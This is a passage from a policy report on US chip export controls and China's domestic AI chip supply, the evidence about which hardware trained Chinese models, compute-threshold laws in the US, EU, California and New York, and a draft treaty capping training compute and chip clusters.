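Huawei, which designs the Ascend series, supplies most of China's own AI chips. ChinaTalk counts about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 of the newer 910Cs, together more than three quarters of the domestic total. Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and others supply the rest. SMIC, China's leading foundry (a company that makes chips for other companies to sell), manufactures Huawei's processors, but its equipment is older than TSMC's.

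The United States and the Netherlands have kept ASML's EUV machines out of China since 2019. SMIC prints its finest circuits with deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, whose light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres, compared with 13.5 for EUV. To draw details too fine for one exposure, SMIC splits a layer's pattern into parts, then prints and etches each in turn. Each extra pass takes machine time and must line up almost perfectly with the one before. SMIC has reached what the industry calls the 7-nanometre generation this way. The German broadcaster DW compares the results to chips that TSMC released in 2018, and quotes an analyst who thinks China may need "a decade or so" to catch up.

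Extra passes also lower the yield, the share of chips on each silicon wafer that work. If defects land at random, the share of chips with no defect is

yield = e^(−area × defects per unit of area).

A factory that makes good phone chips may still struggle with AI processors, because larger chips are more likely to contain defects. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 55% of large AI processors measuring 6 square centimetres would have none, compared with 90% of phone chips measuring 1 square centimetre. With 0.2, those shares would fall to 30% and 82%. These defect rates are illustrative, not SMIC's, and designers can make some defective chips usable by switching off the damaged parts.

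SMIC's output is hard to judge because Huawei also obtained processors from TSMC in breach of the American rules. ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* claims that TSMC made many of the 910B processors and that outsiders don't know how many came from SMIC. Some of the "domestic" chips in the table are therefore the result of another failure of enforcement. If TSMC made many of them, SMIC has been making fewer chips than Huawei's sales suggest.

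High-bandwidth memory, which the United States has restricted since December 2024, may now be the tighter limit. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making it in volume as of late November 2026. Huawei does not name the maker of the memory it ships. 80,000 Hours reports that only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips this year use Chinese-made memory. The others depend on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes.

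The memory shortage has already raised chip prices. Huawei increased the list price of its Ascend 950DT by 20% to 50% within two months, to more than 250,000 yuan, according to TecnoAndroid's *Huawei e Cambricon alzano i prezzi*. The Chinese memory maker CXMT has begun small-scale production of HBM3E, a recent generation of high-bandwidth memory, and Alibaba and Cambricon are testing it.

The Council on Foreign Relations modeled a scenario in which Huawei far exceeds public estimates, making 800,000 AI chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Even then, the computing power of Huawei's output would fall from 5% of NVIDIA's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, because NVIDIA's chips are improving and its sales are growing quickly. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is below 4%, ServerNews reports.

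DeepSeek has announced that it will install 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, according to the Korean news site OhmyNews. Huawei rates each chip at 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, about half the speed of an H100. The site would therefore have the computing power of around 80,000 H100s, as much as the largest AI site in the world had in August 2024.

### DeepSeek in 2024 and 2025

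DeepSeek, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, released its V3 model in December 2024 and the reasoning model R1 a month later. Both came close to the best American models, and DeepSeek said V3 cost under $6 million to train. NVIDIA lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Many commentators concluded that China had caught up and that the export controls had failed.

The $6 million covered only the chip time for V3's final training run, at an assumed $2 an hour per chip. It left out the cost of earlier experiments, staff and the chips themselves. DeepSeek's engineers still achieved a lot with few chips, and they published many of their methods.

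V3 is poor evidence about the stricter rules of October 2023, because it was trained on H800s, which NVIDIA could legally sell to China until then. It shows that the 2022 limit on the speed of links between chips was too weak to stop a capable team from training a strong model.

People in the Chinese AI industry still thought chips mattered. At a closed meeting in January 2025, AI researchers and investors discussed DeepSeek and concluded that demand for computing power remained strong and that "no company has enough" (translated in Schneider, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek*).

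The shortage was easiest to see when people tried to use the models. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K2 in July 2025 and then acknowledged complaints that the model was very slow. DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model to avoid similar trouble. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* links the shortage to Chinese developers' habit of publishing model weights, which lets foreign companies with plenty of chips run the models for customers the developers cannot serve.

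### The chips behind the models of 2026

The leading Chinese models of 2026 probably still relied on American chips, but the evidence about which chips is incomplete. On 12 November, Will DePue's research group, Unemployment Labs, published the analysis behind his claim that Chinese developers had used barred Blackwell chips. The group reports finding traces of these chips in six models, including DeepSeek's V4 models and Moonshot's Kimi K3.

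Kasanmascheff explains the method in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. Before training, software fills a model with random-looking numbers generated from a single starting number, the seed. The chip divides this job among parallel workers, and the number of workers depends on how many processing units the chip has. In a simplified example, one worker fills positions 1, 49 and 97 if there are 48 workers, and positions 1, 41 and 81 if there are 40. Training changes most of the numbers, but some that belong to symbols absent from the training data stay unchanged. Anyone who finds the right seed and layout can reproduce these unchanged numbers.

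DePue searched about six trillion combinations. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a Blackwell B300 exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of numbers, while an H100 could not reproduce them. The group also tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware and says the method was right every time, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise*.

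This is fairly strong evidence that a Blackwell chip generated V4-Flash's starting numbers. It is weaker evidence that Blackwell chips trained the model, because a developer can create those numbers on one machine and train on others. For the other five models, an AMD chip with half its processing units switched off could leave the same pattern, though DePue considers that very unlikely. He says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked his results, but he does not name them, and no outside group has fully repeated the tests on physical chips, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*.

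Even if DePue is right about the training, the developers may have rented the chips legally in another country. His group wrote that the findings "do not establish where the chips were located" (The Vanguard, *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*). The White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned chips in Thailand, according to CFR. China's embassy called the accusations against Moonshot entirely unfounded (Heffernan, 2026, *United States vs China*).

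Other Chinese companies seem to have used older hardware. DePue found traces of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H200 and H800, in the latest models he examined from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun. These three chips leave identical patterns, so the method cannot tell a legally purchased H800 from a smuggled H100. Meituan says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on AI chips it developed itself.

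### How far behind the models are

Chinese AI models have been seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. People often quote a shorter lag of about four months, which is Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate of how far the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, were behind the best closed ones. They treat this as China's lag because most of the leading open models are Chinese, but some Chinese models are closed and some open ones are American.

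Both figures compare when models reach the same test scores, which depends on more than chips. Developers release models at different speeds, and some prepare them for well-known tests. A lag in months also doesn't measure how many customers a company can serve, which has been a visible problem for Chinese developers.

Distillation, in which a developer trains its model to imitate a stronger model's answers to millions of questions, further weakens the relationship between chips and test scores. Anthropic accuses Alibaba of exchanging more than 151 million messages with its Claude models in three months, and China has rejected American accusations of malicious distillation. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) points out that the technique also saves a Chinese developer's own chips, because the American company does the computing that produces the answers.

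The Institute for Progress tried to estimate the effect. It calculated that America's roughly 16-fold advantage in training compute should put its models about 13 months ahead, while the observed lead was about 6.5 months. It attributes the difference to distillation. If the lead grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio, halving it has the same effect as reducing the ratio to its square root:

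√16 = 4.

Distillation would then help China as much as having four times as many chips. But better algorithms or preparation for tests might also account for some of the difference.

The 16-fold ratio cannot refer to all AI chips, although 80,000 Hours describes it as America's advantage in AI computing power. Sixteen times China's 4.6 million H100-equivalents would be 74 million. The world had about 20 million at the end of 2025 and, if that total grew 2.6-fold a year, would have about 52 million a year later.

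By late November 2026 the gap seemed to be widening. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that it could reach nine months. On an index that combines many tests, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Zhipu had reportedly postponed releases because it could no longer get enough advanced chips.

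### The case that the controls buy time

Supporters of the export controls point to the gap in supply between the United States and China. The United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours, which attributes the gap largely to the controls. Chinese companies have had to rent chips, smuggle them or do without, and pay more for domestic chips that are worse for training. Supporters argue that DeepSeek succeeded through skill, chips bought before the rules tightened and, later, imported hardware, so its success does not show that a country can stay near the frontier without such hardware.

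Anthropic, which would benefit from weaker Chinese competitors, argues that compute is what limits Chinese developers, and that closing loopholes in the controls and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* favored keeping the controls but argued that they could at best slow China's efforts, and only if the United States prevented large-scale smuggling and kept Huawei and SMIC from offering a workable alternative.

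Zilan Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, objects in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody she asked in Washington could say how large an American lead would be enough. If a wider lead never makes American officials more willing to slow down and improve safety, the extra time does not serve that purpose, although it could still bring a military or commercial advantage.

### The case that the controls build a competitor

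Critics accept that the controls hurt China at first but expect the effect to reverse. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* describes how public investment, purchasing rules and fear of being cut off have pushed Chinese companies towards domestic chips and equipment. Factories that used to buy the best foreign machines now have a reason to help Chinese suppliers improve theirs.

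Tom's Hardware reports that NVIDIA's share of the Chinese market has fallen below 60% and that Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI chips. Analysts quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect the domestic share to rise much higher. Huawei says its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, will be ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule.

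However, a company can have a large market share even when chips are scarce. If NVIDIA sold nothing in China and Huawei sold every chip it made, Huawei would have the whole market, however few chips it made. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese chips are more competitive for running models than for training them. The Chinese developers that many American officials worry about need chips for both.

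The loss of American influence is clearest in software. Singh reports that most large Chinese companies still train their models with CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system. But each developer that switches to CANN, Huawei's equivalent, finds faults that Huawei can fix, which makes switching easier for the next developer. DeepSeek has begun to switch and plans to train its V5 model mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips in 2027. Once companies have rewritten their software, they may not return to NVIDIA even if the United States lifts every restriction.

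### Why the dispute stays open

We cannot observe how many chips China would have had without the controls. It would certainly have had more NVIDIA chips, but probably not as many as the United States. Heffernan reports that Goldman Sachs projected that five American technology companies would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, compared with $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. If both groups bought the same chips at the same prices, the American companies would add about 7.5 times as much computing power. But the controls also affect spending, since a company has less reason to build a data center when it cannot buy the best chips.

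The effect on Chinese chipmaking is just as hard to isolate. Beijing has treated self-sufficiency in advanced chips as a top priority for many years, as CEIAS's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) explains, so Huawei and SMIC would have received generous support even without the controls. The controls gave the two companies customers who had previously preferred NVIDIA, but also took away the machines and memory they needed to serve them.

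Beijing's own restrictions on the H200 make the effect of the American controls even harder to measure. Tom's Hardware notes that these restrictions protect domestic chipmakers at the expense of AI companies that Beijing also wants to remain competitive abroad. Some of China's shortage in 2026 therefore resulted from Beijing's own choice, as did some of the fall in NVIDIA's market share, which critics usually attribute to Washington. China might have made the same choice without the American controls, but Beijing had learned from them how risky it was to depend on a supplier that Washington could cut off.

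The November rule is a better test than most because it suddenly restricts one large source of computing power. ChinaTalk modeled how much later China will reach a given level of computing power for advanced training. In its model, stopping half of the rented computing power would delay China by five or six months at the end of 2028, with each ten percentage points adding a little over a month. The rule may stop much less, since it exempts recommender systems, and DayOne, which runs the two largest of the Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a short-video company that is probably ByteDance.

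If the controls work as their supporters say, Chinese models should fall further behind American ones over the next two years, and more Chinese developers should postpone releases or limit use. Zhipu's delay fits this prediction, but American companies were tightening their defenses against distillation at the same time, so a longer lag would not by itself show that a lack of chips was responsible. Evidence from companies that do not distill would be more convincing, as would a fall in the total computation used for Chinese training runs relative to American ones.

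DeepSeek's V5 will test the critics' view. If DeepSeek trains it on Huawei chips and it is within a few months of the best American models, China's domestic chip supply will have proved good enough for at least one leading developer. If DeepSeek publishes the weights, outsiders could look for traces of NVIDIA hardware. Volume production of high-bandwidth memory at CXMT would matter more, because it would remove a limit on every Chinese chip designer. CFR forecasts that Huawei's output will fall from 4% of NVIDIA's in 2026 to 2% in 2027. A rise above 4% would suggest that Chinese factories are starting to overcome the controls. Large exports of Huawei's Ascend chips would suggest that NVIDIA had begun to lose customers outside China as well because of the controls.

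## Laws that apply above a set amount of training computation

Export rules govern who may have chips. Another group of laws applies to developers who use more than a set number of operations to train a model. The European Union, California and New York have such laws, and the United States had a federal version for almost fifteen months. Applying any of them requires working out how much computation a training run used, and in practice the developer nearly always does this.

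### Estimating a training run's FLOP

One method starts from the model. For each token of text, training takes about six operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the model). Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, go into the model's prediction, and about four go into working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards. So

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Meta published both figures for the largest version of Llama 3.1, a model it released in 2024. It has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

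6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The other method estimates computation from hardware use, as in the audits proposed for cloud companies. Meta reported about 31 million H100-hours for the same model. At full rated speed that would be 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the chips must have averaged about 35% of that speed. An outsider who knew only the hours and assumed the usual 40% would have overestimated the total by only about 16%.

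The hardware method also shows what a threshold means in chips. Take 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure in most of the American laws, and 100,000 H100s at 40% utilization:

100,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 ≈ 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

10²⁶ ÷ (4.0 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

With 10,000 H100s, the same run takes nearly ten months. Either way, it uses about 70 million chip-hours. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimates that 10²⁶ operations cost about $70 million, at $1.80 per H100-hour. At that price, the run in this example would cost about $126 million, so Heim and Koessler must have assumed that each chip does more work per hour.

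Training computation is harder to count for a "mixture of experts" model, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Using the 37 billion gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. Using all 671 billion gives 6 × 10²⁵, six times the threshold. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, complains that no law specifies which to use, and recommends counting the training of every expert. But the lower figure already includes every expert's training, since it covers the operations of whichever experts handled each token, and the higher figure adds operations that no chip performed.

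Heim and Koessler acknowledge that there is no standard method for measuring training computation, but they don't think the details matter much, because the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, an error of a factor of two equals about six months of growth.

### The laws and their thresholds

| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
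|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences; clusters of 10²⁰ operations per second | Report training plans, security measures and safety tests; report clusters | $10,000 and a year in prison, under the Defense Production Act | Revoked in January 2025 |
| BIS reporting rule (proposed September 2024) | 10²⁶ operations; clusters above 10²⁰ per second | Notify BIS every quarter and answer its questions | The same | Not in force |
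| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025; enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model; report critical incidents | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
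| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

President Biden issued the executive order two days before the Bletchley summit. The order (Federal Register, 2023) required companies to tell the government about current and planned training runs above the threshold, who held the finished weights, and how they protected them. Companies also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful, such as help with a biological weapon.

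The order's second threshold covered computing clusters, regardless of use. Owners had to report the location and total capacity of any cluster in a single data center with fast internal links and a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. About 101,000 H100s reach that speed at 16 bits, roughly enough to finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in a month. The order did not specify the bit length, and at 8 bits half as many chips would reach the threshold. The export rules avoid this problem by using TPP. A cluster of 101,000 H100s draws around 100 megawatts, so satellites could probably have found an unreported one.

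The order also required the Commerce Department to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained very large models. These rules would have covered Chinese customers of data centers in Texas, whom BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access does not cover.

BIS sent a compulsory survey to the leading developers in January 2024 and proposed a permanent reporting system that September. Each quarter, companies would have told BIS about any training run or cluster above the thresholds that they planned for the next six months (Federal Register, 2024). They would then have had 30 days to answer BIS's questions. The proposal no longer required a cluster to be in a single data center, so linked sites could have counted together. BIS expected the rule to affect at most 15 companies, which would together spend about 5,000 hours a year complying.

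Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (The White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). That left the BIS proposal without the order it was meant to carry out.

A developer can try to persuade the European Commission that a model above the EU's threshold does not pose systemic risk. The developer still has to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as the number of users and the quality of the training data.

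### Duties and bans

None of these laws limits the size of model a company may train. They all use the threshold to decide who has to report, test or publish something. New York's legislature came closest to a prohibition in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that barred developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Even under that version, crossing 10²⁶ operations would only have required the developer to judge whether the model posed such a risk. The final version dropped the restriction on release.

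The cap that Miotti and Wasil wanted before the Bletchley summit, like those in proposed treaties, would make it illegal to train a model with more than a set amount of computation. A badly chosen threshold does much more harm in a ban than in a reporting rule. A reporting threshold that is too low gives some companies unnecessary paperwork, but a ban with too low a threshold stops useful and harmless models, and one with too high a threshold leaves a dangerous model legal.

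A ban also gives developers much more reason to cheat than a reporting duty does. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that any threshold adds an incentive to use less computation, since a company below it escapes scrutiny. For a reporting duty, that incentive is small compared with the money developers already stand to save. Training the same model with half the computation would save them tens of millions of dollars, whereas the BIS proposal would have required an average of about 330 hours of work from each of 15 companies. The EU's duties are heavier, and a developer just above 10²⁵ FLOP might well shorten a training run to avoid them. Under a ban, a company would have to stay below the threshold to have a product at all.

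### How officials could check the figure

The EU relies on developers to estimate their own training computation and notify the Commission. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines let them use either the model or the hardware method if they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand a developer's technical documentation, which must include the computation used in training, and to fine a company that supplies false information. For a company with a turnover of $100 billion, the maximum fine is $3 billion.

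California does not require developers to publish the figure or file it with the state. The attorney general can sue a company that breaks the law, and SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers. An employee who had seen the training records could show that a developer had wrongly claimed to be below the threshold, but the state has no routine way to check such claims. A $1 million penalty is less than 2% of Heim and Koessler's estimate of the training run's cost.

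The abandoned BIS rule had the best legal basis for checking compliance, because the Defense Production Act lets officials inspect a company's records and premises and take sworn testimony. But BIS would have relied on companies to notify it first, so it might not have inspected a developer that never did.

Cloud companies' billing records could provide a second source. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which a provider adds up each customer's chip-hours and issues a warning at set fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. The provider can rule a customer out without knowing the utilization. Even at full rated speed, 10²⁶ operations at 16 bits take 28 million H100-hours, so a customer who used fewer cannot have crossed the threshold. With 8-bit arithmetic, the minimum is 14 million H100-hours.

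A customer above that figure may still be innocent, because it may have trained several smaller models. Ansari adds that software for recognising training gets less accurate when a customer spreads the work over several providers. A developer that owns its chips, as Google does, also has no independent provider. An auditor would have to examine Google's internal records or rely on meters built into the chips, and secure versions of those meters don't yet exist.

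Very little of this information reaches the public. Developers of the leading closed models of 2026 publish long documents on safety tests but generally leave out the models' training computation, parameter counts and amount of training data. Outsiders have to guess these figures from a company's known chips, its spending, and the speed and price of its models. The Commission can obtain the figures but has to keep them confidential. Most public evidence on whether thresholds identify the right models therefore comes from 2024 and 2025, and from developers such as Meta and DeepSeek that published their numbers.

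### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept that training computation is a very crude proxy for risk. More computation usually lowers a model's loss, which measures its errors in predicting text. Lower loss usually means greater capability, which usually means more potential for harm. Each of these links is loose, because a model can improve smoothly in loss and then suddenly pass a test it used to fail, and the harm it can do also depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

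Supporters of computation thresholds accept their flaws because the alternatives are harder to use early on. A regulator can test a model for dangerous capabilities only once it exists, and can count its users only after release. A developer can estimate a run's computation before it starts, and must already do so to plan a budget. Knowing this in advance gives the developer time to prepare to protect the weights against theft during training. Runs that use more computation also cost more, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies.

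Heim and Koessler would therefore use the number only as a first filter. Models above it would get closer scrutiny, including tests of what they can do, and the results would determine which safeguards the developer has to keep. A company that had tightened security as a precaution could relax it if the model turned out to be harmless. They compare this with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires any platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks it poses, although reaching that number doesn't in itself make a platform dangerous.

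The EU Act mostly follows this design. SB 53 and the RAISE Act also leave developers to specify in their own frameworks which safeguards a model needs.

### Hooker's objections

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, thinks computation predicts risk too poorly to justify a fixed threshold. She points out that none of the governments explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. Two models trained with the same amount of computation get the same treatment even if only one has had safety training.

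Her main evidence is that small models keep overtaking larger ones. On a public leaderboard, the average score of the best models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat Falcon 180B, with 180 billion.

But the FLOP formula also counts training tokens. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. Falcon therefore took only about five times as much computation as Llama-3 8B (4 × 10²⁴ FLOP compared with 7 × 10²³), though it has more than twenty times as many parameters. BLOOM, another large model that Hooker lists as beaten by smaller ones, had 176 billion parameters but took only about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, less than Llama-3 8B. Her comparisons show real progress in efficiency, but they exaggerate how badly computation ranks models.

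She is more persuasive about specialised models. The executive order set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and by 2024 one such model had used six times that much computation without any obvious increase in danger. A developer could also have avoided the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training data. Heim and Koessler are themselves unsure whether a threshold makes sense for biology, because specialised tools need about a hundredth as much computation as general models and depend more on good data. None of the European, Californian or New York thresholds in the table is designed for specialised models.

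Hooker also objects that the laws apply thresholds to individual models, although companies sell systems. Several modest models that pass work to one another, or one model with a search engine and other tools, can do things that no model in the system can do alone. Adding up the models' training computation would not help much, since the tools add capability without adding training FLOP.

### How fast algorithms improve

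Better training methods let a developer reach the same capability with less computation, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold over time. The rate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed in January 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year.

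*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the gain in training efficiency from better algorithms appears only in very large training runs. Earlier work had estimated the total improvement between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold, but in small models Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold improvement.

The last column shows how long each rate would take to make 10²⁵ FLOP as useful as 10²⁶ is today.

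| Estimate | Improvement per year | Time for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 5.3-fold | 1.4 years |
| Amodei | 4-fold | 1.7 years |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 2.8-fold | 2.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 1.8-fold | 3.9 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | under 1.5-fold | more than 5 years |

If the fast estimates of algorithmic progress are right, a legislature that takes two years to amend a law will always be regulating the previous generation of models. A threshold would last longer if Gundlach and colleagues are right that the companies with the most computation get most of the benefit, because those companies are already above it.

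DeepSeek's V3, which came close to the best American models of late 2024, is the clearest case of a model that a threshold missed. The EU's threshold would not have covered it even if the duties had already applied, and the American threshold was 30 times the computation used to train it. The Commission could have classified V3 by other means, but only after noticing it, and the threshold is meant to bring such models to its attention.

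### Distillation and computation outside the main training run

Distillation can also keep a model below a threshold. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, by the American law firm Fenwick, suggests that a small "student" model could be nearly as capable as the larger "teacher" it imitates, and stay below 10²⁵ FLOP even if the teacher did not. Under the EU Act, computation used to generate synthetic data counts towards the student's total, but the total may still be below the threshold. Suppose a teacher with 400 billion parameters generates a trillion tokens. This takes two operations per parameter per token, because the parameters aren't being updated, or 8 × 10²³ FLOP in all. Training a student with 30 billion parameters on five trillion tokens takes another 9 × 10²³ FLOP. The total is less than a fifth of the threshold.

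New York's legislature tried to close this gap in its June 2025 version of the RAISE Act, which also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million. Such a rule covers a company that distills its own model, but it is harder to apply to one that secretly collects answers from a competitor's model, as Anthropic accuses Alibaba of doing.

Developers have also moved computation into reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts at problems and comes after pre-training, the long initial run on ordinary text. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, partly because later stages usually added about 1% more computation, and at most about 14%, in the large models they knew of. That advice is now outdated. When xAI presented Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pre-training.

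The laws cover later training stages better than Heim and Koessler's recommendation does. SB 53 explicitly counts reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, the EU Act counts activities that improve a model before release, and the BIS proposal had a similar definition, so a developer can't avoid these thresholds by moving work to a later stage. But reinforcement learning makes the total harder to check from outside. Chips spend much of it generating attempts, which leaves most of their arithmetic capacity idle, so an auditor who assumes 40% utilization may greatly overestimate the FLOP.

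OpenAI's GPT-5 illustrates how this shift can weaken thresholds. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training computation than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, despite being more capable. OpenAI had apparently used a smaller model and put more effort into training it after the initial run. This is a counterexample to the argument in Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was current, that the frontier models had consistently been the ones trained with the most computation.

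The drop in training computation from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 is less of a problem for using a threshold as a first filter. GPT-5 was almost certainly still above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but it is less certain whether it exceeded the American threshold of 10²⁶. If GPT-5 was below that threshold and GPT-4.5 above it, SB 53 would have required a separate report for GPT-4.5 but not for the more capable GPT-5, had the law been in force. Epoch AI expected the drop to be temporary, with GPT-6 probably using more computation than GPT-4.5.

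The laws don't count computation used after a model's release. A model can work longer on each problem, produce many answers and choose the best, or read a whole book before it replies. Hooker cites estimates that such techniques and other improvements after training can help as much as 5 to 20 times more training computation would. Heim and Koessler cite the same range, but argue that the techniques help large models too and are unlikely to let a small model overtake one with orders of magnitude more training. GPT-5 is not a proven counterexample, since nobody has shown that it used orders of magnitude less training computation than GPT-4.5. Heim and Koessler suggest setting the threshold about ten times lower than current capabilities would justify, to allow for improvements not yet invented.

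### Which way the number should move

Better algorithms and the growing use of computation after training are reasons to lower the thresholds, while cheaper chips are a reason to raise them. Heim and Koessler cite a doubling of performance per dollar about every two years. At that rate, a $70 million training run would cost $7 million after seven years, and many more companies could afford it.

The EU's threshold covers far more models than it did at first. In July 2024, according to Heim and Koessler, one model available in the EU had officially crossed 10²⁵ FLOP, and researchers estimated that a few others had too. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 worldwide. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it regularly. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, but the Act contains no formula or schedule for doing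 so. Raising it would reduce the burden on developers behind the frontier, but would leave models like DeepSeek's V3 even further below it.

Lowering the compute threshold makes it harder to enforce, because smaller training runs are easier to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that this kind of enforcement fails first at finding unknown facilities. That matters much more for a ban than for a reporting duty on companies that want to sell their models openly in Europe or California.

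Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released each year, as part of an index that also includes measures of performance. This would keep the number of regulated models manageable without a new political decision each year. But developers need to know before training whether the rules will apply, so a regulator would have to use the previous year's models. The regulator would also need to know how much computation was used to train them, which the leading companies do not currently disclose.

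## A draft treaty to cap chips worldwide, and whether cheating could be found

No law in force limits the size of a training run, and no rule limits how many chips an American company may own at home. A treaty could set both limits. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit whose leaders expect superhuman AI built with current methods to kill everyone. It contains fifteen articles and gives the reasoning for each, along with precedents from arms control.

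The draft's first two articles ban the development of artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows how much computation it would take to build such an AI, so the draft limits training runs and chip clusters, and treats any unauthorised AI development beyond those limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. An inspector would therefore not have to prove what the developer intended. Scher and colleagues say their numbers are guesses that need more study, and that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

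### The limits on training

Article IV sets these limits on the computation in one training run:

| Computation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval by inspectors, monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

A training run of 10²² FLOP takes about 7,000 H100-hours at 40% utilization, which costs about $13,000 at $1.80 an hour, the price Heim and Koessler used. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $1.3 million. Many university groups could afford the smaller run, but under the treaty they would first have to hand over their code and data, use only training methods on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The treaty's technical staff could exempt work they consider safe, such as medical technology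 and self-driving cars.

By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty would let people keep using them, and nobody could recall those with published weights. The lower limit on further training is meant to stop anyone from making these models much more capable.

### Why sixteen H100s

Article V requires any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared and monitored facility. The number follows from the training limits. At 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, 16 H100s perform

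16 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

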